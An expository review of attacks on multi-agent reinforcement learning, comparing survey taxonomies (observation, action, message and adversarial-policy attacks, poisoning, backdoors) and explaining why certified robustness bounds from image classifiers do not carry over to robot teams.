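# Attacks on multi-agent reinforcement learning: what the security and privacy surveys classify, and why guarantees from supervised learning do not carry over

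## Multi-agent learning, its attackers and the meaning of a risk bound

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment, each adjusting its behaviour to collect more reward. An agent is any program that receives information and chooses actions. The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) gives warehouse robots, board and video games, autonomous driving and electronic trading as example applications. In all of them, an agent's reward for an action depends on what the other agents do.

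That dependence gives an attacker more ways to interfere. To disrupt a delivery service run by robots, an attacker can falsify a sensor reading, alter a message, tamper with the training data, or park a vehicle in the way. Researchers have classified such attacks in surveys and have tried to prove limits on the damage. Many of the ideas come from earlier work on classifiers, programs that assign a label to an input such as a photograph. Demontis, Gupta and colleagues, in *Security of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, describe the attacks on reinforcement learning as strongly inspired by that earlier work, but add that the transfer is not straightforward. Whether the proofs also transfer is a harder question, and discussing it requires defining some terms.

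### Robots, rewards and three models

Suppose, for example, that three robots carry parcels through hospital corridors. At each time step, a robot moves in one of four directions, loads or unloads a parcel, or waits. Its camera covers a few metres of corridor. It also broadcasts a short message to the other two, for instance about where it is heading. The operator has set a reward of 1 for each delivery and 0 for everything else.

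A robot's policy is the rule by which it turns what it has observed into an action, usually by giving each possible action a probability. Training changes the policy so as to increase the expected return, which is the sum of rewards over time with later rewards counting for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a parcel delivered ten steps from now counts for about 60% as much as one delivered now. One can also read the discount as a 5% chance at every step that the battery dies and the run ends. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the return cannot exceed $1/(1-\gamma) = 20$, so no attacker can reduce a robot's return by more than 20. This limit on damage is useless because it allows for the loss of the entire return.

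A reward carries less information than a label. In supervised learning, each training example comes with the right answer, whereas a reward only scores the action the robot took. Albrecht and colleagues point out that an action with a poor immediate reward may still lead to states where better rewards are available. Conversely, a bad turn may not reduce the robot's reward until fifty steps later.

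Three standard models describe such problems, and most of the proofs in this field begin from one of them. For a robot working alone the model is the Markov decision process:

$$s_{t+1} \sim T(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t), \qquad r_t = R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

The next state of the hospital and the reward depend only on the present state $s_t$ and the robot's action $a_t$, and not on anything earlier. With $n$ robots acting at once, the model becomes a Markov game, also called a stochastic game:

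$$s_{t+1} \sim T(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t^1, \dots, a_t^n), \qquad r_t^i = R_i(s_t, a_t^1, \dots, a_t^n, s_{t+1})$$

Everyone's actions together determine the next state, and each robot $i$ has a reward function of its own. The hospital team, whose robots see only part of the building and work for a common score, fits a third model, the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP:

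$$o_t^i \sim O_i(\cdot \mid s_t, a_{t-1}^1, \dots, a_{t-1}^n), \qquad R_1 = \dots = R_n$$

States change as in a Markov game, but each robot receives only its own observation $o_t^i$ instead of the state, and all the robots share one reward.

A policy in this third setting generally depends on the whole history of observations, because a single observation can leave out something important. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives the common simplification, a policy that uses only the latest observation. The choice affects security because a robot with a memory can keep acting on a false reading after the attacker has stopped sending them.

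Messages do not need a fourth model, because Albrecht and colleagues treat a message as a part of the sender's action that other agents observe but that does not change the state. The observation function $O_i$ can then include lost or garbled messages. An attacker who alters messages affects the same part of the model as a faulty radio, but chooses the faults. The robots also have to learn what their messages mean by trial and error, so an operator may have no codebook for looking up a suspicious message.

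Rewards can be cooperative, competitive or mixed. The hospital team is cooperative, since every robot receives 1 whenever any of them delivers. Two courier firms competing for the same parcels have competitive rewards, which are zero-sum if one firm's gain is exactly the other's loss. Most traffic is mixed, because each vehicle benefits from arriving early and all of them benefit from avoiding a crash. *SoK*, a survey of attacks on multi-agent learning (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2023), gives another mixed case, in which two teams compete and the members of each team share a reward.

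When agents have different rewards, "the best policy" no longer has a clear meaning, so theorists mostly use the Nash equilibrium instead. This is a set of policies in which no agent can raise its own expected return by changing only its own policy. A game can have several equilibria (two robots that meet in a corridor may both keep left or both keep right), and an agent's expected return can differ between them.

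### Learning while the others learn

Suppose robot 1 is learning whether to use a narrow passage. Early in training, robot 2 enters from the far end one time in ten, so robot 1 gets through with probability 0.9. Robot 2 then learns that the passage is a good short cut and starts using it six times in ten. Robot 1's chance of getting through falls to 0.4, so what it learned about the passage is out of date even though the layout has not changed.

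In symbols, the environment that agent $i$ faces is

$$T_i(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} T(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i}) \prod_{j \neq i} \pi_j(a_j \mid s)$$

where $a_{-i}$ stands for the actions of all the other agents and $\pi_j$ for the policy of agent $j$. The rules of the building, $T$, stay fixed. The policies $\pi_j$ change with every round of training, and $T_i$ changes with them. The field calls this non-stationarity.

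Non-stationarity matters for guarantees because the usual proofs that a single learner will settle on a good policy assume a stationary environment. Albrecht and colleagues write that all known convergence results for MARL hold only in restricted games, and mostly for specific algorithms; two of their examples cover games with two agents and two actions each. Standen and colleagues note that independent Q-learning, in which every agent learns as though it were alone, does well in a range of environments despite breaking the assumption. For security, however, good average performance does not replace the missing proof, because an attacker who corrupts robot 2's training also changes the $T_i$ from which robot 1 learns, without touching robot 1.

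One solution would be to train a single controller for the whole team. But with six actions per robot, that controller chooses among 216 joint actions for three robots and 7,776 for five, and it needs a working link to every robot at every step. A common compromise is centralised training with decentralised execution, which the recent tutorial *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents as a response to these difficulties. During training, usually in a simulator, the learning algorithm may use every robot's observations and actions, for example to estimate how good a joint situation is. After training, each robot acts only on its own observations. This eases non-stationarity during training, but it also concentrates the team's data in one place, where a single breach could expose all of it.

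### Describing an attacker

A threat model states what an attacker wants, knows and can change. Demontis and colleagues call these the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability, and divide goals by the kind of harm. A violation of integrity makes the agent do something its owner did not intend, such as delivering a parcel to the wrong ward. A violation of availability leaves the agent unable to do its job. In their example, an attacker alters part of the training data so that the agent never learns certain tasks. A violation of privacy extracts information about the system or the data behind it. For example, a competitor might watch the robots long enough to copy their policy, or someone might work out whose deliveries went into the training set.

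An attacker's knowledge can range from white-box to black-box. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the trained network's parameters, while a black-box attacker sees only inputs and outputs. Demontis and colleagues call full knowledge unrealistic in practice but useful for finding the worst case. In what they call the grey-box setting, which lies between the two, an attacker might observe states and rewards without knowing which learning algorithm the team used.

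Attackers' capabilities differ mainly in when they can act. A test-time attack targets agents that have finished training, for instance by putting a sticker on a door so that one robot's camera misreads it. A training-time attack, or poisoning, corrupts the data, rewards or environment from which the agents learn. Poisoning can also leave a backdoor, behaviour that stays hidden until some trigger appears, so the harm may occur months after the attack.

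Capability also includes the attack vector, which is the channel the attacker uses. It can be observations, actions, messages or the ordinary moves of another agent. The last has no obvious counterpart for a classifier. For example, a rival courier's robot can learn to block another robot by standing in a doorway, without breaking any rules or altering any data.

Someone attacking an image classifier has one fixed image to alter. Standen and colleagues observe that someone attacking a sequence of decisions has to work out when to attack, as well as how and what to attack. For example, a brief false reading as the lift doors open may do more harm than an hour of slight blur. Early attacks changed the observation at every time step, but later ones were effective while changing far fewer observations.

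### The parts of a risk bound

A risk bound is a proved limit on what an attacker can achieve. It has four parts: the class of attackers it covers, a budget that caps what they may change, the quantity it protects, and a confidence level. A phrase like "49% robust" can't be interpreted without all four.

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) specifies the attacker, the budget and the protected quantity for image classifiers. Its method runs a trained classifier on many randomly noised copies of an image and returns the most common label. The theorem covers every attacker who alters pixel values, in any pattern and with any amount of knowledge. The budget limits the length of the alteration, which is the square root of the summed squares of the pixel changes. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a budget of 1.0 allows a change of the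 full 255 brightness levels in one pixel, or about 8 levels in each of a thousand pixels. The protected quantity is the label, which cannot change as long as the alteration stays within the budget.

The method estimates the safe radius for each image by sampling 100,000 noisy copies. The 99.9% confidence level means that, regardless of the attacker's skill, there is at most a 0.1% chance that the sampling yields a radius that is too large.

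On ImageNet, a standard collection of test photographs, 49% of images received the correct label together with a proof that no alteration shorter than 0.5 could change it. The share fell to 37% at length 1.0 and 12% at length 3.0. The classifier tuned for length 3.0 was also less accurate on unaltered images, labelling 44% correctly, against 67% for the one tuned for 0.5.

A bound of this kind, computed for one trained model, is a certificate. It differs from a good test result. Cohen and colleagues argue that when a defence survives every attack its designers try, this shows only that those attacks failed. Stronger attacks later broke many such defences.

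A certificate still does not cover what its third part leaves out. The practical version of the method abstains when the vote among noisy copies is too close. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who stays just inside the certified radius may be able to force abstentions at a high rate. Integrity holds because the label never flips, but the classifier may stop giving answers. This is a nuisance when labelling a photo album, but a more serious problem for a robot halfway across a junction, which has to act at the next time step.

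Other bounds limit how much return an agent can lose, how far poisoned data can change what it learns, or how much information leaks about the people in the data. For example, Qiao and Wang (2024), in *Differentially Private Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play*, prove privacy bounds in which the protected unit is the whole record of one episode between a pair of users.

### From one label to a team

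None of the four parts carries over to the hospital robots unchanged. First, the bound has to specify which robots the attacker can reach. It might cover false camera readings on robot 1 alone, on any one robot of the attacker's choosing, or on all three. It might also cover an attacker who has taken over robot 3 entirely, in which case robot 3 has no policy left to protect and the bound has to describe what the other two can still achieve. Demontis and colleagues note that an attacker can aim a single-agent attack at each member of a team in turn, but that such an attack does not necessarily account for the interactions among them. A bound that treats the robots one by one has the same gap. For example, one forged message from robot 1 reaches both other robots, and they may swerve into the same corridor.

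A robot's next observation depends on where its last action took it, whereas a classifier's next photograph does not depend on the label it gave to the last one. One wrong turn therefore changes what the robot observes afterwards, even if the attacker does nothing more, so the attacker's budget must specify the period it covers. Suppose a delivery run lasts 200 steps and the bound allows alterations of total Euclidean length 0.5, measured over all of one robot's observations together. An attacker who spreads this evenly has about 0.035 per step. If the bound instead allows 0.5 at every step, the total comes to about 7, which permits a much stronger attack.

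The chances of error can also add up across decisions. If three robots make 200 decisions each, and every decision has its own certificate at 99.9% confidence, the only general guarantee is that the probability of at least one false certificate among the 600 is at most 60%.

A risk bound for several agents also has to specify whose reward it covers. The natural counterpart of a label is an action, but an unchanged action is a poor measure of what the hospital cares about. An attack that sends a robot down the other of two equally short corridors changes its action and does no harm, while an attack that changes one action in front of the only lift may stop all three robots. A bound on return avoids this problem, but the return could be that of the robot under attack, the team or the worst-off member. These are the same in a cooperative team with one shared reward, but can differ widely when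 rewards are mixed. Suppose each robot serves its own ward and normally earns a return of 6. An attacker sends robot 3 round in circles, so its return falls to 0, while the other two have emptier corridors and rise to 9 each. The total is still 18, so a bound on the total would hold even though one ward received no parcels.

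## Surveys that begin with the single agent

Most general surveys of reinforcement-learning security start from a single agent and treat everything around it, including other agents, as its environment. The field took many of its categories from these surveys, several of which also cover attacks on teams or by opponents. Anyone deriving a risk bound must first specify a class of attackers, and these surveys are the obvious place to look for one.

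### Five places to interfere

Behzadan and Munir (2018), in *The Faults in Our Pi Stars*, begin by separating security from safety. An agent whose policy provably avoids collisions can still crash when somebody disturbs its sensors. They therefore consider how an attacker could target each part of an agent. With a self-driving car, an attacker can rearrange obstacles on the road (the environment), blind a camera with a laser (the sensors), or spoof the GPS so that the car misjudges its distance from the destination and receives the wrong reward (the reward signal). An attacker can also break into the store of past experience the car learns from, or tamper with the controls so that the car does not take the action it chose.

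Behzadan and Munir also classify each attack by whether it happens at training or test time, and by whether it harms integrity, availability or confidentiality, the usual triad of computer security. Confidentiality here means keeping the agent's reward function, training method and policy secret. They also divide the attacker's knowledge into knowledge of the agent and knowledge of the environment. An attacker who knows the rules of the video game Pong and sees every move can plan several steps ahead, whereas one with a noisy view may have to improvise.

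Their threat model includes a budget, for example at most $B_p$ altered pixels in any one observation and at most one altered observation in every $B_f$. With $B_p = 10$ and $B_f = 20$, an attacker could change up to 100 pixel values over a delivery run of 200 steps. Limiting attacks on a robot requires both numbers, whereas $B_p$ is enough for an image classifier.

Behzadan and Munir call competition between learning agents "adversarial RL" and treat it as separate from security, because an attacker need not be a learning agent. That is true of an attacker using a laser, for example, but the distinction puts a rival courier who learns to block a doorway in another branch of research. The two are not fully separate even in their own survey, which includes an earlier experiment in which they trained one vehicle to make another crash by exploiting its collision avoidance. They classify that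 experiment as an attack on the environment.

Chen and colleagues covered similar topics in *Adversarial Attack and Defense in Reinforcement Learning* (2019). In *New Challenges in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Lei, Ye and colleagues describe that survey as an analysis of attack mechanisms and defence technologies. They prefer to sort attacks by target, the approach most later surveys take.

### The parts of the decision process

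*Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ilahi, Usama and colleagues, 2020) groups attacks by four targets based on the Markov decision process: the state, the reward, the action and the model, which here means the trained network itself. Most attacks in the survey fall under the state, which covers false observations, tampered sensors, altered training data and changes to the surroundings, such as extra obstacles on a robot's map. Attacks on the model either change the network's parameters or copy its policy.

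Two attacks on the action space tamper with the agent's actuators. The myopic attack does as much harm as it can at the present step, while the look-ahead attack plans its changes over several steps. Ilahi and colleagues report that the look-ahead attack did more damage and also worked well with limited resources.

The survey by Ilahi and colleagues includes one attack on a cooperative team, which plays the video game StarCraft II, and lists reasons why such attacks are difficult. The attacker has to estimate the team's reward and then work out how much one agent's mistake will lower it. The observations also contain relatively few numbers to alter. But the survey also reports a hypothesis that cooperation makes agents more vulnerable than they would be alone, since the failure of one may bring down the whole team. It classifies the StarCraft II attack under observations, and attacks by an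 opponent who only makes legal moves under the environment.

That placement is reasonable for a single agent. An attacker can change robot 1's environment, $T_1$, by moving a cupboard, which changes the rules of the building, $T$, or by taking over robot 2, which changes robot 2's policy, $\pi_2$. A taxonomy built on one agent's decision process puts both attacks under one heading. But the cupboard stays where the attacker left it, while robot 2 can choose its next move after seeing what robot 1 did, so a bound that covers every fixed rearrangement of the furniture does not automatically cover a robot that reacts.

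Lei and colleagues organize both the security and privacy halves of their survey by the parts of the decision process, with headings for state and action, environment, and reward. The privacy half includes attacks in which the attacker only observes. For example, someone who watches a trained robot cross a grid may be able to infer where the obstacles are without seeing the map.

They also explain why the target of an attack is a poor guide to its effect. A false state changes the action, the action changes the reward and the next state, and during training all of these change the policy. So their summary table lists the same five possible impacts (state, action, reward, environment and policy) for every target. An operator can use the headings to identify which component to protect, but not to estimate how much an attack on that component could reduce the reward.

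Lei and colleagues cover security with several agents in a short subsection that describes one defence and one attack. The defence trains each agent as if all the others were acting against it. The StarCraft attack has two steps. The attacker first trains a policy to find which action by the chosen agent would most reduce the team's total reward, then alters that agent's observation until it takes that action. The first step depends on the team, but the second could come from work on image classifiers.

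*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) uses a simpler division, between attacks on the dynamics (how the world responds to an action) and attacks on observations (what the agent perceives). The division helps designers choose which attacks to simulate in adversarial training, which exposes an agent to these attacks while it learns. Training on blurred images, for example, gives an agent no practice on a slippery floor. The survey's approach is to train agents for the worst case within a controlled set of uncertainties, and such a set would also be the natural starting point for a bound.

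In *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (October 2025), Wu, Wang and colleagues classify attacks by the same four targets: state, action, reward and model. They cover work published between 2021 and 2025, so their survey is useful for newer methods. They write that they know of no earlier comprehensive review of attacks on deep reinforcement learning, although Ilahi and colleagues had published one with the same four headings. They list OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, which learned to play team and competitive video games, among the field's successes, but their formal model has one agent, one action at a time and one reward function.

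Ilahi and colleagues also report one measure of damage, which none of these headings provides. It comes from Behzadan and Hsu, who define an agent's adversarial regret as the reward it collects undisturbed minus the reward it collects under attack. To estimate the largest regret, the evaluator trains an attacker against the agent and records the result over several episodes. This estimate is a lower limit on the possible damage, whereas a risk bound is an upper limit.

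### Two meanings of "multi-agent"

*Security and Privacy Issues in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mo et al., 2024) divides attacks into those on single-agent systems, those on multi-agent systems and those on privacy. The separate multi-agent category makes that literature easier to find, but the three categories overlap, since multi-agent systems can leak private data too.

The term "multi-agent" can mislead. *Trusted AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (2022), by Ma and colleagues, surveys privacy and security in distributed learning. Its agents are mostly machines that share the work of training, such as phones that each learn from their owner's data and send the results to a central server. The phones do not act in a common environment, so they cannot block each other's paths, but one phone that sends false results can spoil the shared model. The hospital robots could have the same security problem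 if they trained a shared policy from separate records, in addition to the problems that come from meeting in the corridors.

### A catalogue for matching attacks to defences

Demontis and colleagues wrote the most detailed of the general surveys. The first version, posted in 2022, covered more than 50 papers. There they objected that most earlier surveys considered only pioneering work, and that the most recent taxonomy did not help a designer choose a defence for a particular system. The current version covers 86 studies and compares earlier surveys in a table that includes Chen and colleagues but not Ilahi and colleagues.

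To help that designer, Demontis and colleagues describe the victim as well as the attack. Their catalogue records whether researchers tested each attack on one agent or several, whether the victim builds an explicit model of its environment, and how it updates its policy. An on-policy learner uses fresh experience from its current policy, an off-policy learner can also reuse older experience, and an offline learner has only a fixed record. They say the update method determines whether a training-time attack can take effect immediately. For example, a robot that learns only from last year's records will not react to a false reward today, because that reward is not in its training data.

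The remaining columns describe the attacker. They list when the attack happens, what the attacker changes or monitors, whether this involves poisoning, how much the attacker knows, and the goal. One column marks sequential attacks, which require the attacker to know or predict earlier or later states. Another records whether the attacker uses a learning agent and, if so, whether that agent acts inside the victim's environment, stays outside it, or serves as a surrogate, a copy of the victim on which the attacker can practise.

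This last column matters most for multi-agent security because it separates a rival agent in the corridor from a person preparing false images on a laptop. But the catalogue has no columns for how many team members the attacker controls or whether the members share a reward, and a bound on the hospital team's return would need both pieces of information.

Demontis and colleagues also arrange the goals in a grid, according to the data the attacker can use and the kind of violation:

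| Data the attacker uses | Integrity | Availability | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test data | Steer the agent to a chosen state; minimise its return | (empty) | Copy the model |
| Training data | Plant a backdoor; teach a chosen policy in certain states only | Teach a chosen policy throughout; stop the agent learning the intended policy | (empty) |

For example, an attacker who makes a self-driving car leave the road at test time violates integrity. So does one who steers it into a dead end, even if the car's software still rates every turn as the best available. A car with a backdoor drives normally until it meets a stop sign with a yellow sticker. If the attacker chooses the car's policy in certain states, the car might drive well except that it always leaves roundabouts by the wrong exit.

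If poisoned rewards instead teach the car to drive on the wrong side of every road, Demontis and colleagues count this as an availability violation, because the car has no usable policy left. The two kinds of poisoning therefore differ in how much of the agent's behaviour the attacker corrupts. A policy that goes wrong at roundabouts, junctions and car parks would be hard to classify.

The empty cells reflect what researchers have tried, and attackers may well find attacks that belong in them. Researchers have slowed classifiers with "sponge" attacks, which use inputs that delay the system's answer, but Demontis and colleagues found no demonstration of this against reinforcement learning. A late answer could be as bad as a wrong one for a car that has to brake within a fraction of a second. The only privacy attack they found was copying a model, and they found no defence against it.

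Demontis and colleagues say the number of attack algorithms for multi-agent systems is quite limited. In one attack on a cooperative team, a single hostile agent makes physically plausible moves that affect what the others observe, but the others cannot influence it. In another, cars collude against a traffic-light controller by reporting themselves more than once, so that the controller shortens their journeys.

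They found one training-time attack on availability in a multi-agent setting, and it is a borderline case because each learner may be alone in its environment. The attacker faces a series of learners, uses the early ones to estimate how the environment works, and then calculates which false rewards to give the rest. The training-time attacks on integrity in multi-agent settings are all backdoors triggered by another agent's behaviour. For example, a rival can trigger the hidden behaviour by making a particular series of moves, or a nearby car can trigger it by driving in a particular way.

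Defences are even less developed. An operator can install a single-agent defence in every robot, but Demontis and colleagues warn that such a defence may not account for the other robots. They add that none of the multi-agent defences they reviewed is specifically designed to use little computation or to work efficiently with many agents.

### The case for borrowing from classifiers

Demontis and colleagues support their view that attacks on reinforcement learning descend from attacks on classifiers with a timeline:

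| Attack | Against classifiers | Against reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading inputs at test time | 2004–2005 | 2017 |
| Poisoning that ruins learning | 2012 | 2017 |
| Poisoning aimed at particular cases | 2017 | 2018 |
| Backdoor | 2017 | 2020 |
| Copying the model | 2016 | 2021 |

Each type of attack appeared against classifiers one to thirteen years before it appeared against reinforcement learning agents. The earliest example is a spam email that a filter takes for a legitimate one. The 2021 date for policy copying is probably somewhat late, since Ilahi and colleagues also describe an attack by Behzadan and Hsu that copied a policy by imitating its behaviour. An earlier date would shorten the gap but not change the order. According to Demontis and colleagues, the defences also come from work on classifiers.

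There is a technical reason for this history. A standard attack on image classifiers, the fast gradient sign method, alters an image $x$ as follows:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $y$ is the correct label, $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters and $J$ measures the network's error. For each pixel, the attacker works out whether a higher or a lower value would increase the error, and shifts the pixel by $\varepsilon$ in that direction. A deep Q-network, a common kind of reinforcement learner, estimates the return $Q(s,a)$ of each available action and takes the action with the highest estimate. By replacing the image with the agent's observation and the label with its preferred action, the attacker can use the same calculation to push the network towards a different action.

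Behzadan and Munir reasoned in 2017 that a deep reinforcement learning policy must be vulnerable because it has essentially the same structure and function as a deep classifier, and their experiments on Pong confirmed this. An attacker could succeed even without access to the victim's network. More than 70% of the altered images prepared against one network also worked against another trained on the same game.

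If attacks carry over from supervised learning because the networks are alike, some guarantees should too, and at a single time step they do. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues covers any function that sorts inputs into a finite number of classes, and those classes can be actions such as "turn left". This is a solid reason to start from supervised learning, since proving everything again would waste a lot of work.

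The history is weaker evidence about longer runs, because the adaptations often added something that classifiers do not have. Behzadan and Munir describe two examples. A strategically timed attack changes an observation only when the agent strongly prefers its best action to its worst. On five Atari games, it did as much harm by altering 25% of the observations as earlier attacks did by altering all of them. An "enchanting" attack predicts future states, plans a series of actions that leads to a state the attacker chose, and alters each observation so that the agent takes the next action in the plan. In three of the five games, it reached the chosen state within 40 steps in about 70% of attempts.

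The enchanting attack failed in the other two games, which its designers attributed to several randomly moving enemies that their model could not predict. A crowded environment may therefore give some protection against attacks that require planning ahead. It would be unwise to count on this for a team of robots, since trained teammates are probably easier to predict than random enemies.

Behzadan and Munir reject the analogy with supervised learning for poisoning attacks. A supervised learner normally trains on data from a fixed distribution, and the main defences try to detect the shift that poisoning causes. A reinforcement learner's data shifts even without an attack, because the learner explores and the situations it meets change with its policy. Behzadan and Munir conclude that both the attacks and the defences are "fundamentally different". With several learners, non-stationarity should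 make the problem worse.

Their own poisoning attack on Pong shows how an attacker can exploit the learning process. The attacker first trains a network to lose and then builds a replica of the victim. While the victim trains, the attacker alters the screen images so that the losing move has the highest predicted return according to the replica. The victim learned a policy that always lost, in about as many training steps as it would normally have needed to learn to play well.

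A weaker attack had a different result. Behzadan and Munir altered each observation with a fixed probability, starting when the agents had almost finished learning Pong and Breakout. The agents recovered when the probability was 20% or 40%, but not when it was 80% or 100%. After recovering, they did almost as well as undisturbed agents, even when every observation was altered. Behzadan and Munir suggest that an agent needs enough altered examples in its memory to learn what the interference looks like. If so, filtering out only some of the poisoned data, which is a sensible precaution for a classifier, might slow the recovery.

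Supervised learning is a special case of reinforcement learning, as Behzadan and Munir point out. A classifier can be treated as an agent that sees one image, chooses one label and receives a reward of 1 if the label is right. An attack on classifiers is therefore already an attack on some reinforcement learners, but a guarantee for classifiers covers only agents whose task ends after one decision.

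Opponents who use only legal moves are the hardest attacks to trace back to attacks on supervised learning. Demontis and colleagues classify them with other test-time attacks that minimise the victim's return, which would make them descendants of the spam attacks of 2004. The comparison partly holds, because a spammer also leaves the victim's software alone and only sends an email, as anyone may. But the email is the filter's entire input, whereas a rival robot supplies only part of what its victim sees and can also change where the victim can go, for example by standing in a doorway.

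## The survey built for many agents: five attack vectors

An opponent who makes only legal moves and a forged message between teammates do not easily fit a taxonomy based on one agent's decision process. Standen and colleagues gave both as examples of attacks that existing classifications could not accommodate. To their knowledge, theirs was the first survey of attacks on multi-agent reinforcement learning. They describe an attack first by its vector, a concept borrowed from computer security.

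The January 2023 preprint of their survey proposes two formal models of agents under attack. The published version, in *ACM Computing Surveys* (volume 57, January 2025), has one, the adversarial partially observable stochastic game (APOSG). Standen, Kim and Szabo (2026) later adapted the APOSG to attacks on messages in *Finding the Weakest Link*. Judging by that adaptation, the APOSG seems to have kept most of the attacker's settings from the preprint. The definitions and paper counts below come from the preprint.

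### From 350 papers to 57

Standen and colleagues searched ten conferences from 2010 to 2021. These included NeurIPS and ICML for machine learning, AAMAS for multi-agent systems and USENIX Security for computer security. They used two search strings:

- "reinforcement", together with "training" or "learning" and with "adversarial" or "attack", which found 160 papers
- any spelling of "multi-agent", together with "policy" or "learning" and with "adversarial" or "attack", which found 88 papers

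They found another 147 by looking up the papers that cited three well-known works. These counts add up to 395, but the reported total is 350, presumably because some papers turned up more than once. Of these, 85 met the selection criteria, and 57 remained after data extraction.

Standen and colleagues included only papers that contained a test-time attack or a defence against one. The victim had to be either an offline deep reinforcement learner or a cooperative team of deep-learning agents that can each run independently. They rejected papers shorter than five pages and papers without experiments. The experiment requirement matters to readers looking for risk bounds because it excludes papers that prove a limit on damage but don't test it.

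The survey covers only test-time attacks, so it excludes poisoning and backdoors. Poisoning appears only in a warning that an agent that keeps learning during use to adapt to attackers may learn from data an attacker has prepared. Privacy attacks fall outside the survey's definition of an attack, which requires manipulation that lowers the victim's performance. Someone who eavesdrops on the hospital robots to learn which ward receives which medicines neither manipulates the robots nor delays their deliveries.

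### The vectors in the hospital

| Vector | Example | Papers in the preprint |
|---|---|---|
| Observation perturbation | Altering the image from robot 1's camera | about 30 |
| Action perturbation | Making robot 1 turn right when it chose left | 5 |
| Communication perturbation | Altering robot 2's message on its way to robot 1 | 2 |
| Malicious communications | Sending robot 1 a new, false message | 2 |
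| Natural adversarial examples | Parking a rival robot in the doorway | 6 |

Most work on observation perturbation concerns single agents. Of the 32 such attacks in the preprint's main table, only two target algorithms for cooperative teams. Standen and colleagues also describe two special kinds. A patch attack changes a small part of the image, possibly by a lot, as a sticker on a door would. They expect a patch to do less harm than a change of similar size that isn't confined to one area, but nobody had compared the two. A generalisation attack makes a change that a person would easily cope with, such as tilting the camera or shifting the colours.

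The five papers on action perturbation include no attacks on cooperative teams. A perturbed action wastes a step, and it may also leave the agent in a state it rarely visited in training, where it goes on to choose badly. Total reward mixes these two effects, so Standen and colleagues suggest measuring regret, the gap between the action taken and the best one in hindsight, both at the moment of the attack and in the steps that follow.

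In communication perturbation, the attacker intercepts a message, alters it and passes it on. The preprint cited two papers on this attack, only one of which involves reinforcement learning. That paper, *Mis-spoke or Mis-lead* (Xue, Qiu and colleagues, 2022), trained a model to generate harmful messages for teams that had learned to communicate. In the other, *Adversarial Attacks on Multi-Agent Communication* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2021), agents pool the intermediate outputs of their neural networks, in one case to recognise an object from several angles.

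Attacks on images usually make only small changes so that people don't notice them. Standen and colleagues point out that attacks on messages may not need this limit, because people may be unable to read a code that the robots invented. An attacker could then replace the whole message, and a bound that allows only small changes would not cover this.

Malicious communications need less access, since the attacker only has to send a message. In one of the two papers, a hostile agent learned to send messages that increased its own reward, harming the team as a side effect. The other paper covers the attack by colluding cars on a traffic-light controller, which Demontis and colleagues also describe. Neither paper used broadcasts, which is how the hospital robots communicate. Standen and colleagues expect a false broadcast to be highly effective because it reaches every agent at once.

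The survey also suggests that malicious communications may be easier to defend against than altered messages, because the sender is not a trusted source. That is reasonable if the attacker is an outsider, but if the attacker has taken over one of the team's robots, the new messages come from a trusted teammate.

Natural adversarial examples are situations that can arise in the environment without tampering and that the victim handles badly. An attacker can create such situations with an adversarial policy, which is an opponent trained against the victim's fixed policy until it finds moves that make the victim fail. Standen and colleagues call this vector the most feasible of the five, but also the most difficult and the least effective. Their claim about effectiveness is a conjecture, since they cite no experiment that compares the vectors and list such a comparison as future work. They also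 describe one attack of this kind as highly effective in StarCraft II.

### What the attacker knows and wants

The preprint also classifies attacks by information and objective. Besides white-box and black-box attacks, it has a category for attacks that use no information about the victim. For example, an attacker can tilt a camera without knowing anything about the robot's policy.

Attackers can have four kinds of objective. In an untargeted attack, the attacker wants to change the robot's behaviour in any way. An action-based attack makes the robot take a particular action, such as unloading a parcel in the corridor. Both have counterparts in attacks on classifiers, where the attacker wants either any wrong label or a particular one. The other two exist only in reinforcement learning. A state-based attack leads the robot to a chosen situation, such as a dead end, and a reward-based attack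 lowers the victim's reward or raises the attacker's.

Most of the attacks in the survey are reward-based, so a bound on return suits them. But the classification does not include how many robots the attacker can reach, which appears only in the formal models.

### Finding a place for the attacker

Standen and colleagues checked which of the five vectors each of eight existing models could represent. The ordinary Markov decision process, the most common model in the papers they read, can represent none. In it, the robot sees the true state and carries out the action it chose, so an attacker has nowhere to intervene. A version in which the robot sees only part of the state has the same problem, because its observation function describes an imperfect sensor, not an opponent.

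In a Dec-POMDP the agents share one reward, so an attacker who wants deliveries to fail cannot be one of them. In a Markov game the attacker can be a player with its own reward, which allows natural adversarial examples and, if sending a message counts as an action, malicious communications. The same is true of a partially observable stochastic game (POSG), which is a Markov game where the agents receive observations instead of the state.

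The three remaining models build an attacker into a single agent's decision process. In the state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP), a function $v$ replaces the state the agent sees:

$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid v(s_t)), \qquad s_{t+1} \sim T(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$$

If $v$ makes a closed door look open, the robot drives at it, but the next state still depends on the real, closed door. Later work has proved a bound on the loss of return in this model.

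In the probabilistic action-robust Markov decision process (PR-MDP), the attacker sometimes takes over the controls:

$$a'_t = \begin{cases} \text{the attacker's action} & \text{with probability } \alpha \\ a_t & \text{with probability } 1-\alpha \end{cases}$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$, the attacker chooses about 10 of the actions in a run of 200 steps. The noisy action-robust version (NR-MDP) lets the attacker disturb the action by a limited amount, $|a'_t - a_t| < \Delta$. A limit like this suits a speed or a steering angle, but it makes little sense for the hospital robots' six actions, because there is no natural distance between "turn left" and "unload".

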